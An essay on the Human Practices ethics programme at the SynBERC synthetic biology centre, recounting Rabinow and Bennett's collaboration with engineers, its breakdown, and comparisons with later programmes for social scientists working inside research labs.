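# The Human Practices experiment at SynBERC and what it suggests for social scientists in AI labs

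## What was SynBERC, and what were its anthropologists meant to do?

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, was a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley and funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). From 2006 to 2011, two anthropologists, Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, worked inside it and tried to shape the research with the engineers instead of commenting on it afterwards. The arrangement broke down. Rabinow lost the leadership of the ethics programme in 2010 and resigned in 2011, and he and Bennett told their side in *Designing Human Practices* (2012). The case interests people who think about how ethicists and social scientists should work with engineers at AI companies, which also employ them alongside the people who build the systems.

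### The centre and its fourth programme

Synthetic biology is an attempt to make engineering living cells as routine as engineering circuits. Genetic engineers have moved genes between organisms since the 1970s, but largely case by case, with much trial and error. Many founders of synthetic biology wanted standard parts, stretches of DNA with known functions that a designer could order from a catalogue and combine into larger devices. Balmer and Bulpin (2013), in *Left to their own devices*, describe the hope that this "parts-based" approach would make organisms easier to control and predict, and so easier to turn into industrial products. Nobody knew in 2006 how far this would work. Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, remarked that the robustness, complexity and malleability that attract engineers to living systems also make them extremely hard to work with.

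In 2006 researchers at five universities (UC Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, UC San Francisco and Prairie View A&M) proposed a five-year programme to turn the idea into a proper engineering discipline. Jay Keasling, a Berkeley chemist, directed it. Two of its most important projects were already under way. Keasling's laboratory had re-engineered yeast and bacteria as a cheaper source of artemisinin, a malaria drug that manufacturers otherwise extract from a plant. At MIT, Drew Endy and Tom Knight were building an online registry of standard parts. Undergraduates build organisms from such parts in a student competition called iGEM, which had grown within three years to more than a hundred teams.

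SynBERC divided its work into four "thrusts". Parts, Devices and Chassis (the host cells in which devices run) covered the engineering. The fourth, Human Practices, covered ethics, security and the relations between synthetic biology and society, and formally had the same standing as the other three.

NSF officials liked the proposal but told Keasling that the award depended on adding an ethics component. *We have never been ELSI researchers* (Myskja, Nydal and Myhr 2014) retells the anthropologists' account, in which neither the officials nor the scientists who founded the centre had a clear idea of what studying "social implications" would involve, and nobody seemed to mind when the two anthropologists proposed to join as active partners. The invitation somewhat surprised Rabinow, who until then had studied biotechnology as an observer.

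In *Bio-fabrication*, a doctoral dissertation on the work, Bennett (2011) wrote that funders in the United States and Europe had required the human sciences to deal with ethics, security "and, frankly, public relations". If that is right, the founders may have had no design for the ethics programme but still broadly wanted reassurance from it. Bennett also recalled thinking from the start that the chances of success were poor, since elite bioscientists had little reason to change their habits. However, Bennett wrote this after the breakdown, and the 2007 papers are much more hopeful.

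### The quarrel with ELSI

Rabinow coined the name Human Practices to distance the programme from an older model. In 1988 James Watson announced at a press conference, apparently on impulse, that the Human Genome Project would pay for research into its own ethical, legal and social implications. The resulting programme, known as ELSI, ran from 1990 to 2003, and the project allocated $125 million to it. Myskja and colleagues list its early priorities as privacy and fairness in the use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic technologies into medicine, the conduct of genetics research, and education.

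Rabinow and Bennett objected mainly that ELSI researchers worked outside the laboratory and "downstream" of it. Scientists decided what to make, and ELSI researchers then asked what it would do to people. By that point the choice of projects, the funding and the ownership of the results were largely settled. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, a sympathetic review of the book, adds that synthetic biology was a large business from early on, and that commercial interests influence which research gets done and who profits from it, matters that a study of one technology's consequences would miss.

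Their second complaint was that official bioethics proceeded as if one could know the important problems before the science had happened. Bennett disliked the word "implications" for a related reason. Governments were paying for synthetic biology so that it would change medicine, energy and the economy, so those changes were the purpose of the research rather than just an implication of it.

Alternatives to ELSI, now called "post-ELSI", have social scientists work with researchers while the research is going on. Rabinow and Bennett contrasted their own version with existing arrangements. Review boards approve a protocol before the experiment begins, while ELSI-style regulation deals with the applications that follow. Study commissions meet intensively for a short time and disband once they have published a report. The two anthropologists wanted ethical inquiry that would last as long as the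 research did and could redirect it.

They called this collaboration, a term they used more strictly than usual to mean that each side can change the other's problems and habits of work. They distinguished it from cooperation, in which specialists divide the work along existing lines and each hands results to the next. The malaria project was cooperation in this sense. Keasling's biologists engineered the microbes, the Gates Foundation paid for much of the work, and One World Health, a non-profit organisation, was to get the drug to poor countries. It went smoothly because everybody knew from the beginning which molecule they wanted, who would pay and who would deliver it. The anthropologists doubted that the same arrangement would work for biofuels, where none of this was settled and the specialists at the last stage would have no way to make the biologists reconsider.

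The Berkeley group did not use the distinction consistently. A glossary on its wiki page, OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab*, defines cooperation as people with the same skills working together, and collaboration as people with different skills working together. By that definition, the malaria project was collaborative after all, as is almost any large research centre. An engineer who read only the glossary could have agreed to collaborate without suspecting that anyone meant to change how the laboratory worked.

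### Equipment

The collaboration was supposed to produce what Rabinow and Bennett called "equipment", by which they meant a practice that combines claims about what is true, feelings ("affects") and ethical aims to address a specific problem. They drew on Michel Foucault's lectures for the concept, and the word translates *paraskeuē*, an ancient Greek term for preparation.

Their own example makes this much clearer. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment from them. After the scandal broke, the United States set up a national commission to find ways of protecting research subjects. Rabinow and Bennett pick out three elements in its work:

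- a truth claim: human beings are subjects whose autonomy others must respect;
- an affect: outrage at what the researchers had done;
- an ethical aim: to protect people from such abuse by guaranteeing their free and informed consent.

Consent procedures and institutional review boards put the three into practice. A consent form gives a hospital a specific procedure to follow, which outrage alone does not. Bennett adds similar cases, such as the patients' rights rules that followed the AIDS epidemic and the privacy rules for genomic data.

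The scheme also fits people Rabinow and Bennett disagreed with. Leon Kass, the first chair of the President's Council on Bioethics, held that biotechnology puts the essence of the human at stake (the truth claim) and that this should inspire some fear and vigilance (the affect). He thought ethicists should work out in advance what is truly valuable in human life and protect it from scientific excess (the aim). Rabinow and Bennett replied that ethicists who work this way cannot learn anything from biology, because they have defined the human before the biologists begin and expect only threats from them.

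In 2007 the anthropologists did not yet have an equivalent for synthetic biology. They wrote, "We do not yet know what form contemporary equipment will take." They did have a guiding question, which was how to organise such a mixed group of people and institutions so that human flourishing becomes more likely, and three principles for designing an answer.

*Emergence* is the idea that old and new elements combine into something whose significance cannot be predicted from the elements. It requires ethicists to stay close to the work, because problems become visible only as they arise. One example the anthropologists had in mind was cheaper DNA synthesis, which widened the possibilities for misuse just as the internet was spreading know-how and the politics of terrorism were changing. They did not think technical safeguards could deal with that combination.

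*Flourishing*, a translation of the Greek *eudaimonia*, or the good life, was to be the standard for judging the work. It included courage, friendship and justice as well as physical well-being, and it applied to the scientists as much as to the public. The two insisted that it did not mean technical optimisation, or growth for its own sake. One question in the OpenWetWare glossary is what it means to be a scientist today, at a public university or a national laboratory, and how that fits together "in more than careerism and stock options". The engineers had not asked for this question, which was about their own lives rather than whether a product was safe.

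*Remediation* has two senses here, to remedy something and to change its medium. When researchers run into a vague difficulty, the ethicist's job is to state it as a problem that people can try to solve. The malaria project is probably the closest example. Critics feared that people would overuse a cheap drug and that parasites would become resistant. By Rabinow and Bennett's account, the biologists accepted this and began to plan for combinations of drugs, which turned a general worry into a design requirement. Rabinow and Bennett do not claim credit for the change, however, and the objection came from people in public health, who did not need a new kind of ethics to raise it.

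Rabinow and Bennett (2007) were somewhat more specific about uses, naming three in *A Diagnostic of Equipmental Platforms*. The first is pedagogy, which means helping scientists to see how their work forms or deforms them. The second is the watchful assessment of events that change the field, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The third is joint work on shared problems, through regular reflection with selected heads of SynBERC laboratories. As part of this work, in autumn 2007 the Berkeley group ran an undergraduate course in which students presented on malaria, biofuels, intellectual property and tumour-killing bacteria, and it wrote a response to a draft report on the governance of synthetic genomics.

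The same paper gives Human Practices its own entries under headings much like those of the Tuskegee example. The type of claim is "warranted assertion", the affect is "assurance", and the ethical mode is "vigorous insistence". The specialist is a "second order participant", someone who takes part while also observing how the others observe and decide. These entries are thin compared with the Tuskegee ones. The commission could name a truth, a wrong and a remedy, whereas these entries describe a way of working, and the head of a laboratory could not learn from them what to do differently. The commission did have the advantage of coming after a catastrophe. Synthetic biology had not had one, and on the principle of emergence nobody could fill in the entries ahead of time. But this also meant asking engineers to commit to a practice whose content had yet to be worked out.

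The programme's vocabulary cannot have helped. When Rabinow described the programme for general readers in 2009, in the National Humanities Center's *Biopower, Dignity, Synthetic Anthropos*, an anonymous commenter complained of "an impenetrable fortress of technical language". Rabinow replied that molecular biology is just as impenetrable to anyone who does not know what a ribosome binding site is, yet nobody complains about that. This is a fair point about double standards, but the anthropologists needed the biologists to understand terms like "equipment", whereas the biologists could do their work without the anthropologists understanding ribosomes. Balmer and Bulpin, who admired the ideas, say in their review of the book that the ambition was a significant, if not complete, recalibration of how scientists view themselves and their work.

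### Berkeley and MIT

Rabinow's group was only half of the thrust. The centre's own description, OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, divides it between two universities:

| | Berkeley | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Paul Rabinow | Kenneth Oye |
| Type of research | "Fundamental" | "Applied" |
| Subjects | Ethics; ontology | Intellectual property and the commons; security, environmental and health risks |

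Ontology here meant the study of what kind of things the new parts, devices and cells are, and how they differ from the products of older genetic engineering. Oye, a political scientist, had the applied subjects, such as how to reconcile patents with a shared stock of parts and what the public thought of the risks. The fundamental research was meant to inform the applied research.

By Rabinow and Bennett's own definitions, this looks like cooperation, since each group had its field and ideas were to flow one way, from Berkeley to MIT. The fields overlapped, though, because the Berkeley ethics module also included the study of ethical practice in intellectual property and security. Nothing in the 2007 plans prevented people at SynBERC from going to Oye's group for help with a patent or a safety question and never taking up the Berkeley group's invitation to re-examine how they worked.

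### Was "post-ELSI" new?

Myskja and colleagues, three Norwegian researchers, think the contrast with ELSI rests on a caricature. They argue that ELSI was never one method carried out at a distance, and in that sense was "post-ELSI" from the beginning. Watson spoke of thinking about outcomes "from the start", several early ELSI projects attacked the assumptions of the genome project that funded them, and the programme broadened as its members criticised it. Philosophers had also already faced the challenge that Rabinow and Bennett described, of turning from an observer into a participant. Decades earlier, doctors had begun to bring them real cases, and the philosophers had to reinvent their approach to be of any use.

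They also have a practical worry that funders who believe the story of a shift will pay only for collaboration. Some Norwegian calls for proposals had already asked exclusively for "experiments of collaboration", which shut out other kinds of work. A field made up entirely of insiders would have nobody to scrutinise it from outside.

The objection is mostly right about the history. Rabinow and Bennett were not the first ethicists to work closely with scientists, and their claim that the genome project's funders backed ELSI on condition that it stay downstream is stronger than the evidence for it. Myskja and colleagues find some support for the claim in one history of the project, but they also find public statements by ELSI's founders that suggest otherwise.

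But the critics also welcome new experiments in collaboration, and they accept that ELSI acquired the post-ELSI strategies gradually. They report that ELSI money was not available for questioning the genome project itself, and that at least one early reviewer worried about this. That restriction is close to what Rabinow and Bennett meant by "downstream". Rabinow and Bennett had written that much of the existing bioethical equipment still served a necessary function, so they were not proposing to scrap it.

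What happened to their own term is perhaps the best reason to think they had identified something real. In 2008 iGEM added a prize for the best "human practices" advance. The judging criteria asked students how they would sell a project if they had to give away the parts, and what their families thought of their plans. Balmer and Bulpin, who spent ten months with the University of Sheffield's 2010 team, found that human practices in the competition had mostly become an add-on about products and public opinion. When the Sheffield students asked other teams about ethical problems, almost all said they had met none and did not expect to. These teams had adopted the new term but still divided the work in the old way, although nobody had ordered them to stay downstream.

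## What happened between 2006 and 2011, and what do the parties dispute?

Rabinow was not SynBERC's first choice to run its ethics programme. According to *Designing Human Practices* (Rabinow and Bennett, 2012), Keasling began with Stephen Maurer, a Berkeley lawyer with an interest in economics. Maurer wanted a way to monitor "experiments of concern", and he wanted synthetic biologists to vote on rules for the companies that make DNA to order. Orders would be checked against a database of sequences that could be useful in known pathogens. He hoped to present these proposals at Synthetic Biology 2.0, a conference at Berkeley in June 2006, but Keasling and his colleagues took them off the agenda at the last minute without telling him. Rabinow and Bennett write that most people involved thought the proposals reasonable, and they attribute the breakdown to personalities and a struggle over who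 would set the rules. Looking back, they also treat it as an early sign of how Keasling would run the centre.

### 2006 to 2009

Keasling then asked Rabinow and Oye, who had both spoken at the same conference, to lead the programme jointly. Rabinow brought in Bennett, a student at Berkeley's Graduate Theological Union who had worked as a bioethicist on genomics and stem cells. In the autumn of 2006 Rabinow went to Washington, where NSF officials encouraged him to experiment. He and Bennett say they expected this openness to fade once the officials came under pressure to show results.

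Continued funding depended on site visits, in which an outside panel periodically reviewed the centre for the NSF. The Berkeley group presented its work at an early visit and posted its slides and a written reaction on its wiki page, *Rabinow lab*. The anthropologists do not seem to have done badly in the first few years of reviews. Bennett recalls, with some surprise, that several of the NSF officers overseeing SynBERC judged their work favourably.

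The reviewers regularly complained that the centre as a whole lacked coherence. SynBERC had about $5 million a year to divide among 18 principal investigators (the heads of laboratories) at six universities. No laboratory received enough to make it change its plans, and most carried on with research they would have done anyway. At first Keasling held monthly conference calls so that the investigators could run the centre together, but few took part, and he and a small executive group were soon making the important decisions.

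Relations between the anthropologists and the biologists meanwhile got worse. Sharp summarises the book's account of these years as dismissal, disinterest and at times open hostility. Anne Bundschuh's German review, *Rezension* (Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, 2013), points to a lack of reciprocity, since everyone assumed that the social scientists would learn the biology and nobody expected the biologists to learn the social science. Bennett likewise complains that the Berkeley group spent time every week finding out what the laboratories were doing, while people in the laboratories rarely if ever asked about the group's own research.

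The anthropologists chose some of the friction. One of their maxims was "frank speech", which meant telling people in power what one thought was wrong even when this was unlikely to change anything. They also paid close attention to negligence, malice and self-justification in everyday conduct. Bennett admits that biologists and fellow social scientists found this trivial and irritating, but he thought discomfort was a necessary part of serious ethical work. However, people who expect to annoy their colleagues cannot easily tell when the annoyance is deserved.

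### Bennett at the BIOFAB

In November 2009 Drew Endy, who had moved from MIT to Stanford, announced that SynBERC had won money for a BIOFAB, a facility for making standard biological parts professionally. The NSF gave it $1.2 million for two years from that year's economic stimulus funds. Endy directed it with Adam Arkin, a Berkeley bioengineer. Endy and Bennett agreed that Bennett would join as director of Human Practices and write his anthropology thesis about the BIOFAB. Work began on 11 January 2010.

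It looked like a better place for the experiment than SynBERC had been. It had only seven researchers, including the directors, and they worked in one location and met every week. Bennett's task for the first six months was to create an "organizational capacity for ethical self-reflection and strategic orientation" and make it as routine as the laboratory work. The directors had no clear idea of what this would look like, except that it should be practical. One publicly described Bennett as "keeping the bioengineers from slipping into nerd rapture". The other said in private that he wanted Bennett around because "it was useful".

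Both directors were willing to let Bennett work by second-order observation, studying the engineers instead of helping them directly. But they expected this to eventually produce something usable, such as guidelines for licensing and sharing the BIOFAB's materials, an assessment of the criticisms it was likely to face, and introductions to the field for general readers. Bennett had accepted that there would be defined outcomes, so the expectation was not unfair.

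Some of Bennett's observations were also practical. He noticed that Endy and Arkin wanted different things from the same experiments. Endy was satisfied if a set of parts behaved predictably and the BIOFAB could make many of them, while Arkin wanted to know the physical reasons for their behaviour. They seldom discussed this difference openly, and the senior postdoctoral researchers who designed the experiments had to please both. In January 2011 Bennett told Endy that raising such questions had been his most important contribution. Endy agreed that the team leaders had not yet "synched up" with his view, and reminded Bennett to finish his reports.

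Arkin was less receptive when the subject was further from the laboratory. In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had synthesised a bacterium's entire genome and transplanted it into a cell. Bennett suggested to Arkin that this raised questions close to old debates about natural law, the idea that nature contains norms that people can violate. Arkin answered that nature is simply nature, that nobody can violate it, and that Bennett was opening the gates to irrationalism. He then told Bennett that the BIOFAB should not offer opinions on these questions.

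### The NSF's finding and Rabinow's replacement

By then the Berkeley group had lost the NSF's support. In March 2010 the NSF reported that SynBERC's security and risk work seemed in places "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental". It added that "a change in leadership will be necessary to facilitate significant progress". Jennifer Gollan quoted both passages in the New York Times on 22 October 2011, in an article that GMWatch reposted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011).

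Bennett describes the same weeks as an attack on the group, which took up most of its time and energy for two months. He blames SynBERC's Industrial Advisory Board, which represented companies. By his account, Rabinow kept insisting in public that publicly funded research should be judged by whether it helps people flourish rather than by prosperity. He says members of the board attacked Rabinow for this, then helped arrange his removal in private consultation with NSF officials.

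Only Bennett's word supports this version of the motive. SynBERC's administrative director, Kevin Costa, provided some independent evidence that the companies were unhappy. He told Gollan that they had asked Rabinow's team for practical advice and never got it. They may have objected to Rabinow's philosophy, the missing advice, or both. The NSF's spokeswoman declined to discuss the reasons. Sharp, who was firmly on Rabinow's side, still called the removal "mysterious and largely unexplained" after reading the whole book.

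The NSF wanted the matter settled within 60 days. According to Bennett, the administrators asked Rabinow to help find his successor, and he gave them three names, but they kept him out of the interviews. They rejected one candidate as too critically minded for the communications work they now wanted, and another because close ties to the security establishment might bring unwelcome scrutiny. If Bennett is right, the second rejection was odd, because the NSF had just criticised the centre over security.

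The third person Rabinow proposed, Endy, accepted in early September 2010. Gollan reports that Endy replaced Rabinow but doesn't mention that Rabinow had proposed him. Bundschuh dates Rabinow's removal to March 2010, probably because the NSF made its demand then. Gollan and Bennett date the actual change to about six months later. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher.

### Two departures

Endy appointed Megan Palmer, a bioengineer from MIT who had volunteered in science education, as his associate director. Palmer went on a "listening tour" to find out what the centre's scientists wanted from the programme. Endy planned work on laboratory safety, on ownership and sharing, and on building a community. He also proposed a category called "mind the gaps", under which the Berkeley group could continue its research on ethics and preparedness with some protection from its critics. Rabinow pointed out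 that no formal protection yet existed.

Bennett's reports for the BIOFAB were going slowly. He had finished the first in February 2010 and sent it to all of SynBERC's principal investigators, but as far as he could tell only one member of the BIOFAB team, Vivek Mutalik, read it closely. Endy asked for plainer language and a less critical tone. He then asked Bennett not to circulate two later drafts. One was about the iGEM student competition, and Endy feared it would create a rift between the competition and the BIOFAB. The other was about what it meant to give the BIOFAB's technology away, and he thought technical readers would not have the patience for it. Endy complained in January 2011 that the reports were still not done, and Bennett replied that he had been waiting for Endy's comments. Bennett admits that writing his thesis also slowed him down.

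SynBERC's annual report came out a few weeks later. Endy had renamed the programme the "practices thrust" without telling the Berkeley group, and the BIOFAB's section listed Bennett as a participant but did not mention his work. Endy conceded that he should have handled the name differently. He left out Bennett's work because he did not expect Human Practices to continue at the BIOFAB, and omitting it was easier than explaining why nobody would replace Bennett.

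The Berkeley group declined to present at the annual review in March. When a member of the Scientific Advisory Board asked Endy what else might come under "mind the gaps", he replied, "Nothing comes to mind."

Bennett left the BIOFAB that month. In his thesis he presents this as an ethical decision, writing that "loyalty to truth and seriousness required an exit" and that telling the truth to people who did not want to hear it had become exhausting. By the time he confronted Endy about the annual report, he had already agreed to help found the Center for Biological Futures at Fred Hutchinson in Seattle, so the omission was probably not what made him leave.

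This account comes entirely from Bennett's thesis, which he wrote for a committee that Rabinow chaired, and Endy and Arkin might well tell it differently. But Bennett reports several things that reflect badly on him, such as the late reports and his "mixed" success in keeping to his own method, which makes his account easier to trust on facts than on other people's motives.

Rabinow resigned from SynBERC in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also gave up their research positions there.

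### The quarrel in the New York Times

Gollan's article appeared three months later and made the dispute public. The NSF had granted SynBERC about $23.3 million, she reported, and Rabinow had received about $723,000 over five years, or roughly 3 per cent of that. She does not say whether the smaller sum was his salary or also covered his group's research. The people she interviewed gave these accounts:

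| | Rabinow and his student Anthony Stavrianakis | SynBERC |
|---|---|---|
| Security proposals | Rabinow set out practical methods in memorandums, papers and talks with Keasling, and the centre largely ignored them. | Keasling: Rabinow failed to communicate what he wanted to do, and failed to do it. |
| Who should have led | The scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to the society that funds them. | Costa: the scientists looked to Rabinow to lead, while he waited for them to show more enthusiasm. |
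| Practical advice | The work was not hard to understand, and a plan for communicating with the public was not Rabinow's job. | Costa: Rabinow never produced a handbook that scientists or companies could understand, or advice on what to tell the public in a disaster. |
| Danger | Someone could acquire harmless-looking DNA sequences and build a deadly virus. It is untrue that "everything is under control". | The centre uses the same DNA and proteins as biologists have since the 1970s, and they pose no new threat. Keasling: synthetic biologists police themselves, and the terrorist scenario is "kind of far-fetched". |

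Gollan's article does not quote the memorandums, so we can't tell from it whether Rabinow's proposals were practical. But Bennett, who was on Rabinow's side, gives Keasling's complaint some support. He writes that at both SynBERC and the BIOFAB there was "a constant demand to produce first-order deliverables", meaning direct help with the engineers' goals, and that refusing this demand provoked indifference and hostility. A director who wanted a handbook could reasonably describe such a refusal as not doing the job. Rabinow and Bennett would reply that they had a different job, which the NSF had encouraged them to invent.

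Costa's version, in which each side waited for the other, is the most plausible of the three. It fits Bennett's complaint that the biologists never showed any curiosity. Costa also claims that the managers "were always interested" in security measures, which is harder to accept given what happened to Maurer, who had offered them some in 2006. But the Maurer story comes from Rabinow and Bennett, who had their own reasons for telling it.

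Rabinow has a point about the communication plan, since it is not obvious why an anthropologist should write a company's message to the public after an accident. He is less convincing when he says the work was easy to understand. Balmer and Bulpin, who admired it, warn that readers of the book need to know the writings behind it and the group's many working papers.

SynBERC and Rabinow were mostly discussing different dangers, so both could be right. SynBERC's answer was about the materials in its own laboratories, while Rabinow worried about what outsiders could do with the same techniques and with sequences from public databases. He said that companies that synthesise DNA could not tell what the pieces would do once a customer joined them together. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, also told Gollan that a "deranged individual or terrorist" might create and release a deadly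 virus.

### Was it a dispute about biosecurity?

Gollan calls Rabinow a "biosafety expert" who resigned amid complaints that the centre was not doing enough to prevent a biological disaster. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis Bennett completed in the same year. Bennett writes that most social scientists and policy experts working on synthetic biology were preoccupied with risk, safety and security. He says the Berkeley group designed its work to concentrate instead on the scientists' habits, relationships and institutions, and whether these made the scientists more or less able to speak the truth.

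The group defended this choice by arguing that a risk, in the technical sense, is a danger that someone can calculate from a series of past events. Synthetic biology had not yet had any conspicuous accidents or attacks, and the ones people feared most were unlikely but very destructive. Bennett therefore doubted that the usual methods of risk assessment would do much to prevent them. One can prepare for a disaster without knowing its probability, so this argument does not show that security deserved less attention, but it does explain why the group produced few conventional security products.

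*Human Practices*, Rabinow's slides for a talk as director of the programme, has the same emphasis. The subtitle mentions security, but the "metric" he proposes is flourishing. SynBERC had also assigned security risks to Oye's group at MIT. The NSF's criticism of the security research nonetheless led to a change in the leadership of the whole programme, so Rabinow bore the consequences.

Security was always part of the Berkeley work, though. The group had SynBERC funding for research on preparedness, and the later chapters of the book, Rabinow and Bennett's record of 2009 and 2010, include one on "dual use" (research that can serve harmful as well as good ends) subtitled "From Safety to Malice". So Rabinow did not invent his concern for the newspaper. The NSF also had good reason to expect more, because worries about security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were part of why it had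 insisted on the programme. The NSF's word "observational" was probably fair too, since the group called its own method second-order observation.

Gollan's press report implies that Rabinow resigned in 2011 because nobody listened to his warnings about bioterrorism. He had already been replaced in 2010, and Bennett's account implies that this was because he questioned whether prosperity was the right goal for science. The two accounts are compatible because they explain different events, but Gollan's leaves out most of the group's five years of work.

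### The book and its reception

*Designing Human Practices* came out in 2012. Rabinow and Bennett wrote the chapters between 2006 and 2010 and made only minor changes afterwards, so that readers could follow how their expectations had shifted. The book is therefore better evidence than a memoir would have been, though it still gives only one side's account.

The two sides agree that the programme disappointed nearly everyone. Bennett writes that it failed to meet the expectations of SynBERC's administrators and biologists, the NSF, and the anthropologists themselves. But when SynBERC's research director expressed regret that the experiment had not been successful, Bennett "vehemently disagreed". In his view, an experiment succeeds if people learn from it what went wrong and how to design the next one. That standard is defensible for research, but the NSF had funded the programme for a different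 purpose.

Synthetic biologists disliked the book. Balmer and Bulpin report that some found it deliberately obscure, while others called it an undignified airing of dirty laundry. Scholars in science and technology studies, who might have been allies, complained that Rabinow and Bennett had ignored much of their work on the same problems, and Balmer and Bulpin agree. They add that the quarrel made it harder for social scientists elsewhere to set up their own collaborations. Natural scientists and engineers had begun to use Rabinow's name in conversation as shorthand for their anxieties about what the human sciences were doing in synthetic biology at all.

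## Which explanations of the failure survive comparison with similar projects?

The biologists who turned Rabinow's name into a shorthand were in effect blaming him for what went wrong. There are at least three other explanations. The biologists had the money and the standing, so perhaps nobody could make them change anything they didn't want to. The NSF demanded an ethics programme without defining it, which let each side imagine a different one. Or the engineers may have been unable to read or use what the anthropologists wrote.

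All four conditions held at SynBERC, so we cannot tell from this case alone which of them mattered. Similar projects can help, because most of them lacked at least one.

| If the main cause was | we should expect |
|---|---|
| Unequal power | social scientists elsewhere to fail too, or to survive only by serving the scientists' aims, unless they have money and authority of their own |
| An undefined mandate | projects with an agreed task to go better, even where the scientists keep control |
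| Unusable work | scientists to take up short, plain or practical work, whoever produces it |
| The people | the same centre to do better under new leaders, and members of the Berkeley group to run into trouble elsewhere |

SynBERC's own history counts against the simplest versions of these explanations. Maurer's security proposals were practical, but Keasling dropped them. Oye's group at MIT had the same low standing relative to the biologists as Rabinow's group, and the same vague instructions from the NSF, but it continued its work.

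### Did the experiment fail?

Bennett would object to calling the experiment a failure, because he counted an experiment as a success if people learned from it. In his thesis he calls this one "resolutely successful" by most scientific and philosophical criteria, and presents its lessons as maxims for the next inquiry. A sympathetic critic had written that existing power relations doomed the experiment from the start. Bennett replied that some kind of failure was inevitable, but that it did not lie in the experiment itself. The main finding was that the anthropologists could study the biologists' habits but could not work with the biologists to change them, and could only work on their own.

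It is hard to see what result at SynBERC would have counted against this claim. Collaboration with the biologists would have been a success, but so was explaining why they did not collaborate. According to one of the maxims, second-order observation often provokes irritation, indifference and attempts to silence the observer, so even the biologists' annoyance fitted the theory. The experiment could have failed only if the group itself had decided that it had learned nothing.

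Later projects offer fairer tests, though. The lessons of SynBERC should have helped Bennett at the BIOFAB. He went there with them "ready in hand", to work for directors who had agreed to have him, and left after fourteen months with much the same complaints. That counts against the maxims as a guide to collaborating, although they may still describe accurately what goes wrong. And if unequal power blocked the work at SynBERC, later social scientists there should not have done much better, unless the balance of power had shifted or they were attempting something different.

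### Synberc after Rabinow

They did do better, by their own account. In 2019 three former Synberc investigators, Oye, Palmer and Evans, sent the NSF's biology directorate a memo about working with social scientists, *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects*. The directorate was collecting ideas for new research institutes. They call Synberc's model "integrated but unequal". Social scientists worked inside the centre, with less money and less freedom than they would have had in one of their own. But the social sciences and humanities' share of the centre's NSF funds grew from about 10 per cent to about 25 per cent.

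The memo lists research on gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), opiate synthesis, human gene editing and the screening of DNA orders. The screening work was close to what Maurer had proposed in 2006. The social scientists also helped with intellectual property and with how Synberc and iGEM were run. Their relationships with engineers, companies and regulators took years to build but outlasted the centre.

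Even so, they had to raise outside money, and they relied heavily on an industrial advisory group for credibility inside Synberc. This was probably the board that Bennett blamed for Rabinow's removal. If so, the companies turned against a social scientist who questioned their goals and later backed others who worked on risk and governance.

So Bennett's diagnosis holds up better than the growing budget suggests. The newcomers had more money, but they still needed industry's approval, and most of the subjects they list are ones a company or regulator would want studied. Oye and colleagues include ethical and ethnographic research among Synberc's activities, but none of their examples involves engineers re-examining their own habits, which is what Rabinow had wanted.

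The three also had a stake in the verdict. Oye had led the MIT half of Human Practices, Palmer had been Endy's deputy, and all three were asking the NSF to fund more work of this kind. Their short history of Synberc leaves out the breakdown, and they give no source for the percentages.

### The nanotechnology centres

The memo contrasts SynBERC with a "separate but equal" model. In nanotechnology, the NSF had set up centres for social research apart from the laboratories. Arizona State University received $6.2 million over five years and UC Santa Barbara $5 million, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006). Each sum was several times what Rabinow had received at SynBERC.

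These researchers chose their own topics and had secure budgets. Oye and colleagues say the social scientists produced substantial scholarship but worked too far from the laboratories to know what was coming, and so could not influence it. If that is right, money and independence do not give social scientists power over the science.

David Guston, who directed the Arizona State centre for eleven years, has a higher opinion of what it achieved. Guston and Daemmrich (2025), in *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act*, point out that the centre paid a third of the tuition and stipend of some doctoral students in science and engineering in exchange for their time. Some of these students worked social questions into their dissertations. The OECD has endorsed the centre's general approach, "anticipatory governance", which combines foresight, public engagement and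 work with scientists. Most of this influenced training and policy rather than what a laboratory did next, so it does not really contradict the memo.

Guston had also been an external reviewer of SynBERC. He concluded that grafting social science onto an existing research programme, however distinguished the social scientists, is "not a recipe for success". In the same response he describes an engineering research centre, unnamed but very probably SynBERC, where social science was a condition of the award and did not arise from the proposal's vision. The two sides lacked a shared vocabulary and respect for each other, and ended up alienated.

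This is the best outside support for blaming the mandate. But Guston has a stake too, because he wants the NSF to fund more centres like his own. The programme that later received a quarter of Synberc's NSF money also began as the same add-on, so a bad start need not lead to failure.

Oye and colleagues recommend combining the two models, with social scientists inside the research centre but with more autonomy and money than Synberc gave them. They have several practical suggestions for the NSF:

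- require a social scientist or humanities scholar among the leaders of every preliminary proposal;
- draw money and reviewers from more than one directorate;
- put social scientists on the site-visit teams, and have mixed groups report to them;
- house the disciplines together where possible, and pay specific people to act as brokers between them;
- expect lasting tension over whether the social research is relevant, and make room to discuss it.

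Most of these would have helped at SynBERC, whose founders looked for an ethicist only after the NSF had insisted on one. But under the memo, site-visit teams would also judge how useful the social research is to the whole project's design and strategy. Rabinow would probably have failed that test sooner, since the NSF faulted his programme in 2010 for observing too much.

### STIR and the single sheet of paper

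The Arizona State centre was not entirely cut off from laboratories. It also housed Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR, which sent social researchers into laboratories with a fixed method of questioning. Erik Fisher had developed the method as a doctoral student working with a thermal engineering laboratory in Colorado. Stavrianakis (2015), in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, describes it from the inside, as one of the ten researchers who used it. It consists of a sheet of paper with four boxes:

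- *opportunity*: a situation in which someone has to make a decision;
- *considerations*: whatever bears on the decision;
- *alternatives*: the courses of action available;
- *outcomes*: what the scientist chooses, in the light of the rest.

The visitor fills in the sheet with a scientist who has a real decision to make, and repeats the exercise as the research goes on. This is meant to help scientists notice concerns they already have but do not normally voice, and perhaps act on them.

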